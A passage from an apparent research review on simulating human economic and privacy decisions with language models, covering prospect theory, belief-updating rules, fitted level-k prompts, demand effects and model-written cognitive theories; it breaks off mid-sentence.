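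A prompt can also describe how people weigh their options instead of listing their errors. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) tested this with two theories about online privacy. In one, people weigh the benefits of sharing information against the risks, and in the other they decide with limited time and knowledge. Adding these theories to the prompt improved simulated behavior by about 3 points on average across four models, and by more where the simulation had been poor. The simulated users began to consider who might see the information instead of refusing to share any.

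### What it takes to use prospect theory

A model can state that losses loom larger than gains and still be unable to predict what percentage of people will make a given choice. A bet with equal chances of winning 110 dollars and losing 100 has an expected value of 0.5 × 110 − 0.5 × 100 = 5 dollars, so someone following the expected-value rule would accept it. Loss aversion explains why some people might reject the bet, but it doesn't specify how many will.

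Prospect theory replaces the dollar amounts with subjective values. A common form is

v(x) = x^0.9 for a gain of x

v(−x) = −L · x^0.9 for a loss of x

where L says how much more losses count than gains. The exponent of 0.9, which makes each extra dollar matter a little less, is only an illustration, as are the other numbers here. With L = 2, winning 110 dollars has a value of 68.7 and losing 100 has a value of −126.2.

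The theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights:

w(p) = p^0.6 / (p^0.6 + (1 − p)^0.6)^(1/0.6)

This gives a 50% chance a weight of about 0.416. A one-in-a-thousand chance gets a weight of about 0.015, fifteen times the true probability. The value of the whole bet is then

0.416 × 68.7 − 0.416 × 126.2 ≈ −23.9

Refusing the bet has a value of 0, so the theory predicts that a person with these parameters will refuse.

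That is still a yes-or-no answer. To predict what percentage accept the bet, the forecaster needs a rule for errors, such as logistic quantal response. Under this rule, the share who accept is 1 / (1 + exp(−λV)), where V is the value of the bet and λ is the precision.

| Weight of losses, L | Precision, λ | Value of the bet | Share who accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 2.3 | 53% |
| 1.5 | 0.05 | −10.8 | 37% |
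| 2 | 0.05 | −23.9 | 23% |
| 2 | 0.2 | −23.9 | 1% |

All rows but the first are consistent with the slogan that losses loom larger than gains, yet their forecasts range from 1% to 37%. The slogan also doesn't show how acceptance varies between bets. With L = 2 and a precision of 0.05, raising the prize from 110 to 250 dollars raises the bet's value to 7.4 and the predicted share who accept from 23% to 59%. A model that has learned only the slogan may predict refusal in both cases.

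To apply a theory such as prospect theory, the model has to carry out the arithmetic and needs suitable parameter values, which a verbal summary doesn't provide. Even the right parameters can't make up for a wrong theory, and Ge and colleagues note that researchers still debate how well prospect theory describes human choice.

### Putting the equation in the prompt

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, gave models both the equations and the parameters. These equations describe how people change their beliefs, rather than how they choose between gambles. The setting is the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, whose trial records run from 1674 to 1913. A prosecutor presents the evidence in three rounds, and a model acting as the court estimates the probability of guilt and decides whether to convict.

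The study centers on four rules for changing beliefs. Suppose the court starts at a 50% chance of guilt, and the evidence is four times as likely if the defendant is guilty.

| Rule | How it treats the evidence | Belief in guilt afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian updating | Gives it the weight that probability theory requires | 80% |
| Affine distortion | Moves the Bayesian answer back toward the starting belief, here halfway | 65% |
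| Motivated updating | Also moves it back, by an amount that depends on the evidence | Between 50% and 80% |
| Grether's α–β model | Raises the prior to the power α and the strength of the evidence to the power β, here 1 and 2 | 94% |

The formula for affine distortion is χ · (starting belief) + (1 − χ) · (Bayesian belief), with χ = 0.5 in this example. In Grether's model, the evidence multiplies the odds of guilt by 4² = 16 instead of 4, which gives odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%.

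Cheng and colleagues conclude that large models can follow such rules from a prompt, but small ones can't do so consistently. The next table shows how often, as a percentage, each model convicted after the first round when the prosecutor led with the strongest evidence.

| Model | Bayesian | Affine | Motivated | Grether, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87 | 26 | 77 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87 | 37 | 53 | 98 |
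| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56 | 7 | 22 | 88 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94 | 98 | 91 | 94 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 85 | 47 | 96 | 95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47 | 41 | 51 | 74 |

The first three models convicted less often under the rules that hold beliefs back and at least as often under the rule that exaggerates the evidence. GPT-OSS-120B barely responded to the rules, although it is far larger than the Llama models. The models also disagreed widely when given the same rule and parameters, with conviction rates ranging from 7% to 98% under affine distortion.

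Part of this disagreement arises because the equations describe beliefs and, like prospect theory, need a further rule to predict choices. With a starting belief of 50%, none of the four rules can move a belief from one side of 50% to the other. A court that convicts whenever guilt is more likely than innocence would therefore reach the same verdicts under all of them. The verdicts changed, so the models either required stronger proof than that or did not follow the equations exactly. Cheng and colleagues did not tell the models what level of proof to require.

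### Training small models on the equations

Since prompting worked poorly in small models, Cheng and colleagues trained three of them, with 7 or 8 billion parameters each, to follow the equations. They fine-tuned the models with reinforcement learning, giving a higher reward the closer a model's stated belief came to the equation's result. On parameter values outside the training range, the average error fell by 26.5%. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 23.7 to 17.5 percentage points.

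This is a gain in following instructions, because the target was the equation's answer and not any person's belief. The gain carried over unevenly to other rules. When Cheng and colleagues trained the models on Grether's rule alone, the models became much better at Bayesian updating, which closely resembles it, but their average error on motivated updating grew from about 19 points to about 26. Training on a mixture of rules worked better, reducing errors on three rules outside the mixture. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to those three rules' similarity to Bayesian updating.

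A model that can imitate different kinds of reasoner can also serve as a practice opponent. Cheng and colleagues trained the same three small models as prosecutors, rewarding them for raising the court's belief in guilt. GPT-5-mini played the court. Some prosecutors faced only Bayesian courts, while others faced courts that followed a variety of rules. In tests against varied courts, the prosecutors with varied training moved beliefs 2.5% to 12% further than those trained only against Bayesian courts. The smallest gain was Mistral-7B's, from 44.5 to 45.6 points out of 50.

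Cheng and colleagues also tested the prosecutors against courts with parameters estimated from real Old Bailey verdicts. Varied training helped two of the models much more there, raising Llama-3.1-8B's effect from 25.7 to 44 points, but Mistral-7B did slightly worse with it than with Bayesian training. The court was a language model in every test, so the results don't show that these prosecutors would be better at persuading people.

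The study compares models directly with human decisions only in its test on real verdicts. Cheng and colleagues estimated α, β and the level of proof required for conviction in each of 446 court sessions. They gave seven models either equations with these values or a description of a person with the corresponding tendencies, and compared the models' verdicts with the real ones in ten sessions. Five models matched 4.7 to 9.1 percentage points more verdicts with the equations than with the descriptions, including GPT-5.4, which rose from 73.6% to 78.2%. The two Llama models matched about 2 points fewer with the equations.

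The comparison favored the equations because their parameters came from verdicts in the same sessions, while the descriptions conveyed only whether α and β were above or below 1. At least some of the improvement may therefore come from the human data used to set those parameters, which a prompt based on theory alone would not have.

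## Can prompts based on theory be fitted to human data and used in new games?

Prompts fitted to human choices in one game can improve predictions for games nobody has played, at least with GPT-4o and for people's first move. The main evidence comes from Manning and Horton, who used theory to choose which prompts to try and human data to set each prompt's weight.

A researcher first writes candidate prompts based on a theory of the behavior in question and fits them to human choices in one game. If the fit is poor, the researcher revises the prompts and refits them. The researcher then tests the fitted prompts on a different game for which human choices also exist. If the prompts predict choices better than the unprompted model there too, the researcher uses them to predict a new game.

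The unprompted model here is GPT-4o given only the rules of the game. A simulated player is GPT-4o given the rules plus one of the prompts, and the prediction is the distribution of choices across many simulated players.

### Fitting a mixture of prompts

People playing the same game choose differently, and a single prompt rarely reproduces that variety. Manning and Horton therefore give different prompts to different simulated players and look for the best proportions. They call this the selection method. In symbols, it means choosing weights w to

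minimize d(P, Σ wᵢ · Pᵢ), with every wᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ wᵢ = 1

where P is the distribution of human choices, Pᵢ is the distribution of the model's choices under prompt i, and d is a measure of the distance between two distributions.

Suppose a simplified money request game allows only three requests, and a researcher has three prompts. Prompt A describes someone who takes the sure amount, B someone who thinks one step ahead, and C someone who thinks two steps ahead. The figures are invented percentages.

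| Request | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C | People | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 23 | 33 | 23 |
| 19 | 10 | 80 | 20 | 48 | 37 | 48 |
| 18 | 0 | 10 | 80 | 29 | 30 | 29 |

Weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 fit perfectly. For a request of 20, for example, they give 0.2 × 90 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 23%. A perfect fit isn't always possible. If 95% of people asked for 20, the closest the researcher could get would be 90%, by putting all the weight on prompt A. Getting closer would require a negative weight on another prompt, but weights are shares of simulated players, so they can't be negative.

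For a new game, the researcher keeps the weights and reruns the prompts. If the new rules removed the bonus for undercutting, a model that followed the prompts sensibly would choose 20 under all three, so the mixture's prediction would move to 20. The researcher thus reuses what the weights capture about people and relies on the model to predict what each kind of person would do under the new rules.

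### Level-k prompts for the 11–20 game

Manning and Horton fitted their prompts to data from the 108 students who had played Arad and Rubinstein's basic 11–20 game, in which a player earns a bonus by asking for exactly one shekel less than the other player. They wrote ten candidate prompts, most of which described a level of reasoning or a range of levels, and the fitting gave some weight to five of them.

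| Prompt, in short | Weight |
|---|---|
| Level 0, takes the most guaranteed money | 6.5% |
| Varies between levels 1, 2 and 3 | 46.9% |
| Varies between levels 0 and 4 | 1.3% |
| Varies between levels 0 and 5 | 33.9% |
| Picks randomly among the lower numbers | 11.4% |

The prompt "You are Homo Economicus", the perfectly rational person of economic theory, received no weight. The prompts overlap, and quite different weights might fit nearly as well, so the weights are not estimates of how many people reason at each level.

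Without a prompt, GPT-4o chose 19 in 87% of 1,000 attempts, while the students mostly chose 17 or 18. The next table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human choices, where zero is a perfect forecast. The last column, calculated from the students' choices, gives the divergence of a forecast that assigns all ten requests the same probability. Manning and Horton used the cycle and costless versions of the game only for testing. These versions change when the bonus is paid and what undercutting costs.

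| Version | Unprompted GPT-4o | Fitted prompts | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (used for fitting) | 2.7 | 0.3 | 0.54 |
| Costless | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| Cycle | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.82 |

The fitted prompts cut the divergence by 89% in the basic game, 84% in the costless version and 71% in the cycle version. These reductions are relative to the unprompted model, a weak baseline that did worse than a uniform guess in all three. The fitted prompts also did better than the uniform guess, by a larger margin in the two test versions than in the game used for fitting.

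The size of these divergences depends on how zero probabilities are handled, because the measure, like log loss, is infinite when a forecast gives no chance to something that people did. Nobody asked for 12 in the basic game and 4% did in the costless version, yet Manning and Horton report a finite divergence of 1.26 between the two groups of students. A tiny probability must have replaced the zero, which still heavily penalizes a forecast that leaves out a choice people made. This penalty raises the divergence for the unprompted GPT-4o, which hardly ever asked for anything but 19.

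Some of the improvement may have little to do with level-k reasoning. Every level-k prompt first told the model it was a human with the usual biases. The simulated players also reasoned about the game before choosing, but the unprompted model apparently did not. Manning and Horton don't report how well those two changes work by themselves.

### Prompts that fit only one game

A prompt can match human choices without capturing the reasons for them. In the dictator game, "You randomly choose numbers between 6 and 9" fits what people give out of 20 dollars but fails when there are only 5 dollars to divide. The same problem occurred with real data. Manning and Horton wrote ten prompts of the form "You always pick 17", one for each possible request, and fitted their weights to the basic game. Each prompt's weight became the percentage of students who made that request, so the fit was perfect.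 But the mixture made the same prediction for the other two versions, where people chose differently, and it did worse there than the unprompted model.

Two more sets of prompts could not fit even the basic game. One set named 20 historical figures. The fitting put 89% of the weight on Julius Caesar and the rest on Confucius, and the divergence fell only from 2.7 to 2.16. The other set used the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types, which many psychologists regard as unscientific. The fitting put all the weight on a single type, with a divergence of 2.36. Nearly all of these simulated players asked for 19, whoever they were supposed to be, so no set of weights could produce a wide range of requests.

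These comparisons show that an arbitrary persona is not enough, but not that level-k is the right theory, because a Julius Caesar persona is a weak alternative. A harder test would compare the level-k prompts with another serious account of the same behavior, such as quantal response.

### Four new games

The cycle and costless results were already published when Manning and Horton designed their prompts, and GPT-4o may have been trained on them. Manning and Horton therefore invented four games, preregistered their design, prompts and weights, and ran the simulations before collecting any human choices. Three games adapted the basic, cycle and costless versions to use numbers from 1 to 10 and a bonus of 10 points. The fourth used numbers from 1 to 7. The human players were 955 people recruited online. Each played one game and had a 10% chance of being paid a dollar per point.

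The fitted prompts' divergence from the human choices was 53% to 73% lower than the unprompted model's. Their divergence was lowest, at 0.16, in the 1–7 game. None of the arbitrary sets of prompts did better than the unprompted model in more than two of the four games. The fitted prompts were also closer to the human choices on four other measures of distance, except in the costless game, where the unprompted model was slightly closer on one measure: how far probability would have to move along the number line to make the two distributions match.

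In two of the three games, the basic and cycle games, the fitted prompts predicted the new participants' choices better than the Tel Aviv students' choices did when shifted down by 10. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the students were a different population playing for different stakes, and a small sample leaves some numbers unchosen, which this measure penalizes. Still, the comparison is useful because a forecaster with a new game often has nothing better than an old experiment on a similar one.

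### Tuning numbers inside a prompt

Manning and Horton's second technique, which they call the construction method, uses one prompt with adjustable numbers instead of a list of finished prompts. In their test, the prompt told the model how much it cared, on scales from 1 to 10, about the total payoff, its own payoff and fairness. The human data came from six dictator games that Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin published in 2002, each a choice between two ways of splitting money with someone else.

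Manning and Horton searched for three simulated players, each with three numbers, whose combined choices came closest to people's. The nine numbers can be set in about a billion ways, and testing each combination means querying the model many times, so they tried only 20. They picked the first five at random and chose the other 15 with Bayesian optimization, a search technique that uses the results so far to decide which settings to try next.

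| Simulated player | Total payoff | Own payoff | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 10 | 2 |

Player 1 cares as much as possible about both its own payoff and fairness, player 2 cares little about anything, and player 3 is selfish. These settings make GPT-4o answer more like the participants, but they do not represent three types of person.

In the six games used for fitting, the average gap between the shares of people and of simulated players who chose a given option fell from 42 percentage points to 20. Manning and Horton then tested the same three simulated players on 20 two-stage games, in which one person either accepts a split or lets a second person choose between two other splits. The gap fell from 52 points to 17 for the first person's decision and from 29 to 15 for the second's. Predicting 50% every time would have missed by about 21 points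 for the first person and 27 for the second, so the fitted players improved on that simple forecast by about 12 points for the second person's decision but only about 4 for the first's.

The gain was smaller in eight new three-player games, which Manning and Horton gave to 494 people. The error fell by about a fifth, from 25.9 points to 20.6. People were fairly evenly split in seven of the eight games, so a forecast of 50% might have done as well. Manning and Horton also tested a control template about liking a certain television show, taxidermy and swimming. It never beat the unprompted model in the fitting games, whatever numbers were filled in.

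Fitting a prompt to six games at once makes it harder for the prompt to succeed by memorizing amounts. The gain still may not carry over to a game with a different structure, and results from the three-player games suggest that much of it can be lost.

### A random sample of 1,500 games

Results from four games chosen by the researchers can't show how the prompts would do in other games, so Manning and Horton defined a large family of games in advance and drew from it at random. In each game, two players pick a whole number. The games differ in the lowest and highest numbers allowed, the points a number earns, the size of the bonus, the rule for winning it, and the gap between the numbers that some of these rules require. In one game, players choose a number between 5 and 14 and earn that number minus two, and both get 10 more points if their numbers differ by exactly 6. In some other games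 the bonus requires both players to choose the same number, and in others it requires the sum of their numbers to be even. The family contains 883,320 distinct games.

They drew 1,500 games and recruited 4,500 people, about three per game. After exclusions, 4,249 people and 1,490 games remained. The simulated players came from the level-k mixture fitted months earlier to the 108 students, with no further adjustment.

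For each human choice, Manning and Horton divided the probability that the fitted prompts gave it by the probability that a rival forecast gave it. They averaged the natural logarithm of this ratio over people and then over games. Against the unprompted model, the average was 0.43, so the fitted prompts typically gave people's actual choices about 1.54 times as much probability (e^0.43 ≈ 1.54).

Three people are far too few to estimate the distribution of choices in any one game, but the aim was to estimate the average advantage across the family, and the precision of that estimate depends mostly on the number of games. Because the games were a random sample, the estimate applies to the whole family, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.48 to 1.59.

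To avoid zero probabilities, Manning and Horton assumed that 20% of choices were random in every forecast except the cognitive hierarchy's, which already includes random players. The third column of the table is calculated from their averages, and the last column shows the share of people who made the choice with the highest probability in each forecast.

| Forecast | Advantage of the fitted prompts | Probability relative to a uniform guess | People who made the likeliest choice |
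|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted prompts | – | 1.22 | 24.3% |
| Nash equilibrium | 1.38 | 0.88 | 30.4% |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 1.48 | 0.82 | 28.5% |
| Unprompted GPT-4o | 1.54 | 0.79 | 16.8% |
| Uniform guess | 1.22 | 1 | – |

All three main rivals did worse than a uniform guess, which treats every number as equally likely. The fitted prompts beat that guess by 1.22, and this margin is a better measure than 1.54 of how well they capture human behavior. Mixing enough randomness into the unprompted model's forecast turns it into a uniform guess, so mixing in the best amount would make it at least as good as that guess. The fitted prompts could therefore beat this softened forecast by at most 1.22, which limits how much of their advantage can be credited to the theory.

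Equilibrium and the cognitive hierarchy correctly predicted the most popular choice more often than the fitted prompts did, and equilibrium would have been better for making a single best guess about a player's move. But the fitted prompts better predicted how choices were spread, which is the aim of calibration, because the other two put too much probability on their top prediction. In 86% of games, every number that people chose was also chosen by at least one fitted simulated player, whereas the equilibrium covered everyone's choice in only 18%.

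The margin over equilibrium also depends on the assumed share of random choices. It is 2.52 if that share is 5% and 1.18 if it is 30%, the highest value that Manning and Horton tried. Most of the games have several equilibria (one has 10,051), so the researchers also needed a rule to select one, and a different rule would have given different forecasts.

Manning and Horton added the comparison with the cognitive hierarchy model after readers of an early draft suggested it, so it was not in their registered plan. They set the model's average number of reasoning steps to 1.5, as Camerer and colleagues recommend. Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated lower values, around 0.55, which would make about 58% of players choose at random instead of 22%. Since even a uniform guess beat the model at 1.5, a lower value would probably have narrowed the gap between the model and the prompts. Manning and Horton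 acknowledge that another value might predict better but note that they had no data from these games to choose one. They also chose the prompts' weights without such data, using a single other game, which makes the prompts' success across such varied rules more impressive.

The advantage appeared in more than one kind of game. The fitted prompts were not significantly worse than any rival under any of the 11 bonus rules, and they did about equally well when players could share the bonus and when they competed for it. But they were significantly better than the uniform guess under only seven of the rules.

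### Other models, later rounds and other uses

All of these results come from GPT-4o, and the weights partly correct for that model's tendencies, such as requesting 19. Other models have different tendencies. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, had open-weight models play the 11–20 game without fitted prompts. On a scale where zero is an exact match to the Tel Aviv students, eleven models scored between 0.06 and 0.64. Only three did better than a uniform guess, which would score about 0.19. The weights would therefore probably need to be fitted again for another model.

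Refitting may not be enough if the new model is less sensitive to the prompts. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, makes models less sensitive to instructions about who they are. Developers use this kind of training to build reasoning models. If a model reaches the same move whatever level it is told to think at, the mixture will have no variety, much as with the historical figures. Nobody has yet shown that this happens with level-k prompts.

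The experiments also cover only people's first encounter with a game. People learn over repeated rounds, and a prompt that fixes someone's level of reasoning doesn't specify how they learn. In a public goods game, players decide how much to put into a common pot that is multiplied and shared, and people typically contribute less over the rounds. Bin Tareaf found that eight of eleven models started close to the human contribution but none finished close to it. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), contributions by Qwen 2.5 models of every size stayed flat or rose. Neither study used fitted prompts, but both suggest that matching people's first moves won't by itself reproduce how they learn.

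The method also leaves the choice of theory to the researcher. This was easy for the 11–20 game, because Arad and Rubinstein had designed it to reveal levels of reasoning. A forecaster predicting how shoppers will respond to a new kind of discount has many theories to choose from. Testing on a second game can expose a bad choice, but a researcher who keeps revising the prompts until they pass will eventually overfit them to that game too. Registering the final prompts before collecting new data, as Manning and Horton did, guards against this.

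Their data can't support a prompt for each individual, since nearly everyone made only one choice. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026), which reuses these games, instead builds its profiles from combinations of game design and choice. It uses 596 designs to build the profiles and keeps 884 others for testing.

Both researchers disclose a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose software ran the simulations, and Horton advises Anthropic. They therefore stand to gain if simulated participants become widely used. Preregistration limits how far these interests could have shaped the main results, but they could still have influenced which games and comparisons the researchers chose.

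Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, agree that the random sample gives a valid estimate of accuracy for the defined family of games, even if the model has memorized some of them. But they argue that accurate predictions don't make simulated participants a substitute for real ones. If a model predicts slightly too high donations for one political group and slightly too low for another, its average error could be zero, but a study comparing the groups would still get the difference wrong. For conclusions that have to be reliable, they recommend also collecting some human responses in the new study and using them to correct the estimate.

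## What happens when the model is shown real human choices?

Examples of human choices easily shift a model's answers, but often toward those examples rather than the full range of what people do. If a prompt lists ten students who asked for 17 or 18 shekels in the 11–20 game, the model becomes more likely to continue with another 17 or 18.

From such a list, a model can learn the answers themselves and keep producing 17 and 18, or it can learn a rule about people, for instance that most of them undercut the highest number by two or three steps. Only the rule would carry over to Manning and Horton's version with numbers from 1 to 10, where it gives 7 and 8.

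### The 11–20 game with human answers in the prompt

Gao and colleagues ran the 11–20 game 1,000 times with each of eight models in early 2024. The more advanced models mostly asked for 19 or 20, which reflects shallower reasoning than the Tel Aviv students showed. GPT-4 asked for 19 every time. GPT-3.5 was the exception, with answers even more spread out than the students'. Some models misread the rules. When asked to explain their requests, both Claude models sometimes claimed that the bonus went to whoever asked for one shekel more.

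Gao and colleagues then gave the models sets of three worked examples, each a request with the reasoning behind it. One set had requests for 20, 19 and 18, and another had rare requests for 11, 12 and 13. They also let GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 consult Arad and Rubinstein's original paper, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on 108 answers in the published proportions. They also tested Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that other researchers had fine-tuned on about ten million human choices.

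The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the students' choices, where 0 means an exact match and 0.69 no overlap. The last row is calculated from the students' choices.

| Model | Rules only | Examples 18–20 | Examples 11–13 | Original paper | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.13 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | – | – | – | 0.01 |
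| Claude 3 Opus | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.38 | – | – |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.42 | – | – |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.36 | – | – |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.61 | – | – |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.61 | – | – |
| Centaur | 0.20 | – | – | – | – |
| Uniform guess | 0.14 | – | – | – | – |

The examples from 18 to 20 brought all eight models closer to the students, but none came as close as a uniform guess. A model can lower its divergence just by spreading out its answers, so a lower divergence doesn't show that it used the examples. Telling Llama-3-8B to take a deep breath and work step by step cut its divergence from 0.39 to 0.19, as much as the examples did, although that instruction contains no information about people.

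The original paper includes the full table of students' answers, so a model consulting it could have matched them exactly by requesting each number in the right proportion. GPT-4's answers were only slightly closer to the students' than a uniform guess, and its average request was 18.5, compared with their 17.1. Knowing the percentages is evidently a different skill from producing them one answer at a time. Gao and colleagues always asked the models to choose a number and never asked what share of people would choose it.

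Only the fine-tuned GPT-4o was statistically indistinguishable from the students (p = 0.34). The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 came close but differed significantly. With 108 students, chance would produce a divergence of about 0.01, so GPT-4o's match was about as good as the data could show. But GPT-4o was reproducing answers from its own training data, and the match weakened in a second run. Its average request rose from 17.4 to 17.9 and the standard deviation fell from 1.45 to 1.0, both further from the students' figures (17.1 and about 2).

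Given only the rules, Centaur came closer to the students' choices than any of the eight models did under the same conditions, but not as close as a uniform guess. Adding demographic details didn't help the other models. Gao and colleagues recruited 143 Americans to play the game and put each person's age, income, religion and other details into the prompt, but the models' answers became no more varied.

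The study appeared in *PNAS* in June 2025 with its conclusion unchanged, but Gao and colleagues reworded the abstract's first sentence to attribute human-like "responses" to models instead of "reasoning".

### Do models guess which answer the researcher wants?

Gao and colleagues interpret these results as a demand effect. In experiments with people, a demand effect occurs when participants work out what the experimenter hopes to see and supply it. On this reading, the examples show the model which kind of answer the user expects rather than teaching it to reason like a person.

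The averages show that most of the models did not simply copy the examples. After the high examples (20, 19 and 18), Claude 3 Opus mostly asked for 17. The reasoning in each example went one step further than in the one before, and 17 is the next step. GPT-4 averaged 12.5 after the same examples, far below all of them. After the low examples (11 to 13), GPT-3.5 asked for 14 every time. Only the two Llama 2 models seem to have copied, since their scores after the low examples are what a model would get by always asking for 11.

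Claude could equally have answered 17 because it guessed what the researcher wanted, continued a number pattern, or sensibly applied the reasoning it had just read. It is impossible to tell which from the prompt, which introduced the answers only as "three examples" and didn't mention that people had given them. A model therefore had little reason to treat them as evidence about human behavior. Three requests are also very little evidence of how a whole population chooses, so even a perfect learner would have done poorly.

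A better test, which Gao and colleagues did not try, would keep the examples fixed but change what the prompt says they are. For example, the prompt could present them as the opponent's earlier moves, then ask the model either to play against that opponent or to predict its next move. A model that had learned something about the opponent would undercut those numbers when playing and repeat them when predicting. If it gave the same answer in both cases, it would only be following the text.

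Their fine-tuned GPT-4o offers a more direct test of whether a model has learned a rule, because a model that had should also do well when the game changes. *Can AI Stand in for Your Consumers?* (Lee, 2026), a presentation by one of the study's authors, reports that the model failed in a simple variation of the game. It gives no figures, but the result is consistent with the model having learned the answers rather than a rule.

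This leads Lee to a broader objection, that calibration requires human data and a researcher who has the data already knows what people do. That is a good argument against simulating the same people in the same game. It is weaker if the correction also works in a new game, as Manning and Horton's fitted prompts did, or for a new decision by the same person.

### A person's own earlier choices

A model can't copy answers from records of what a person did in a different task, because the options are different. If those records improve its forecast, the model must have used something more general. *Cross-Centaur* (Asano, Suganuma et al., 2026) collected such records from 601 Americans, who made more than 260,000 decisions in 12 tasks. The tasks fall into four categories: learning which options pay off, weighing risks and delays, judging categories and quantities, and dealing with other people.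 Each participant did all three tasks in two of the categories.

The prompt describes one task, lists everything the person did in it, and then describes a second task, in which the model has to predict the same person's choices. Asano and colleagues made their own version of Centaur by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, on Centaur's training data. They then fine-tuned that model on pairs of tasks from about 80% of their participants and tested the result, Cross-Centaur, on the remaining participants.

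When the two tasks differed, Cross-Centaur's log loss was 0.04 to 0.08 lower than their Centaur's, so it typically gave people's actual choices a probability 4% to 9% higher. But Cross-Centaur, unlike Centaur, had trained on these 12 tasks, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with them. To measure how much the person's own record helped, Asano and colleagues replaced it with a stranger's record from the same task, or left it out. The table shows Cross-Centaur's log loss in each case.

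| Record in the prompt | Learning from payoffs | Risk and delay | Categories and quantities | Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own | 0.774 | 0.790 | 0.780 | 1.065 |
| A stranger's | 0.798 | 0.858 | 0.786 | 1.119 |
| None | 0.810 | 0.889 | 0.804 | 1.125 |

A person's own record helped most in decisions about risk and delay, where Cross-Centaur gave their actual choices about 7% more probability than it did with a stranger's record. The gain was about 6% in social tasks and less than 1% for categories and quantities, so the model learns a little about the individual. A stranger's record also led to better predictions than no record, perhaps because it shows how people in general behave, or perhaps only because Cross-Centaur had never trained on prompts without a record.

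Without the special training, personal records did not reliably improve predictions. They helped the original Qwen3-8B in the first two categories but made its predictions worse in the other two. In social tasks, its log loss was 1.63 with no record, 1.76 with the person's own record and 2.12 with a stranger's. Adding a numerical summary of the person's tendencies to the prompt, or asking the model to reason explicitly first, made its predictions even worse.

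Asano and colleagues also withheld whole tasks from training. Cross-Centaur predicted choices in the withheld tasks better than their Centaur did in 9 of 12 cases, but the average improvement in log loss was only about 0.006. The largest gain, 0.053, was in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split of some money and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Cross-Centaur did worse by 0.031 in a task about dividing money between oneself and someone else. The average gain in this comparison was just as small for tasks in the training data, so the result is little help in estimating how much is lost in moving to a new task, but it does give reason to expect only small gains from this method in unfamiliar tasks.

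Some evidence suggests that Cross-Centaur represents individual tendencies internally. Asano and colleagues trained small classifiers to read a person's tendencies, such as a taste for risk, from the model's internal activity. For risk and delay, accuracy was 75% when the record came from another task in the same category, compared with 54% for their Centaur. The two models differed little in the social tasks. At least in one learning task, Cross-Centaur also made people look more alike than they are, because its predictions of how well each person would do covered a narrower range than the real results.

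Other ways of describing a person to a model have also produced small gains. Lee cites a set of 19 studies with 164 outcomes in which detailed personal profiles raised accuracy from 0.734 to 0.748, compared with 0.746 for basic demographic details alone. The profiles came from people's answers to hundreds of questions, so the studies didn't directly test the use of past behavior, but the results suggest that more information about a person doesn't necessarily improve a forecast.

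### Letting the model write the theory

A language model can also read the choices and write a theory of them as computer code. The code then makes the predictions without the language model. This makes copying the choices harder and gives researchers a formula they can inspect.

*Generating Computational Cognitive Models using Large Language Models* (Rmus, Jagadish and colleagues, 2025) introduces a system of this kind called GeCCo. The language model receives a description of the task, some participants' choices and a code template, and proposes three theories with adjustable parameters. GeCCo fits each theory to a second group of participants and reports the best one back to the model, which then proposes new theories. The paper compares the best theory after ten rounds with the best published theory on a third group.

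One task was a choice between two options described by four yes-or-no features, each with a known validity (roughly, how reliably it points to the better option). The theory that Llama 3.1 wrote gives each option the value

V = Σ xᵢ · vᵢ · dⁱ, for i = 0, 1, 2, 3

where xᵢ is 1 if the option has the feature and 0 if not, vᵢ is the validity, and d is a discount on later features. Suppose the validities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and option A has only the first feature while B has the other three. With d = 1, B wins by 2.1 to 0.9. With d = 0.3, B's value shrinks to about 0.32 and A wins. One number thus moves a simulated person from weighing everything to relying on the best single clue.

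Rmus and colleagues scored theories by the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = k · ln(n) − 2 · ln(L)

where k is the number of parameters, n the number of choices and L the probability the theory gave to all of them. Lower is better. Llama's theory scored 39.4 and the published one 52.0. The published theory needs four parameters where Llama's discount needs one, and with about 70 choices per person that saving alone would account for the whole gap. The new theory may therefore be simpler without predicting any better. Across tasks on decisions, learning, planning and memory, GeCCo's theories matched or beat the published ones and explained about as much of people's behavior as Centaur did. The main contributors were the feedback between rounds and the language model's reasoning ability.

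Games are closer to the forecasting problems discussed so far. Xie, Yu and colleagues, in *Automated Human Strategic Behavior Modeling via Large Language Models*, presented a similar system, AutoBM, at the AAAI conference in 2026. They used 38,287 records of the ultimatum game to model how much the first player offers. The best formula AutoBM found gives an offer of share a, out of a total of o, the utility

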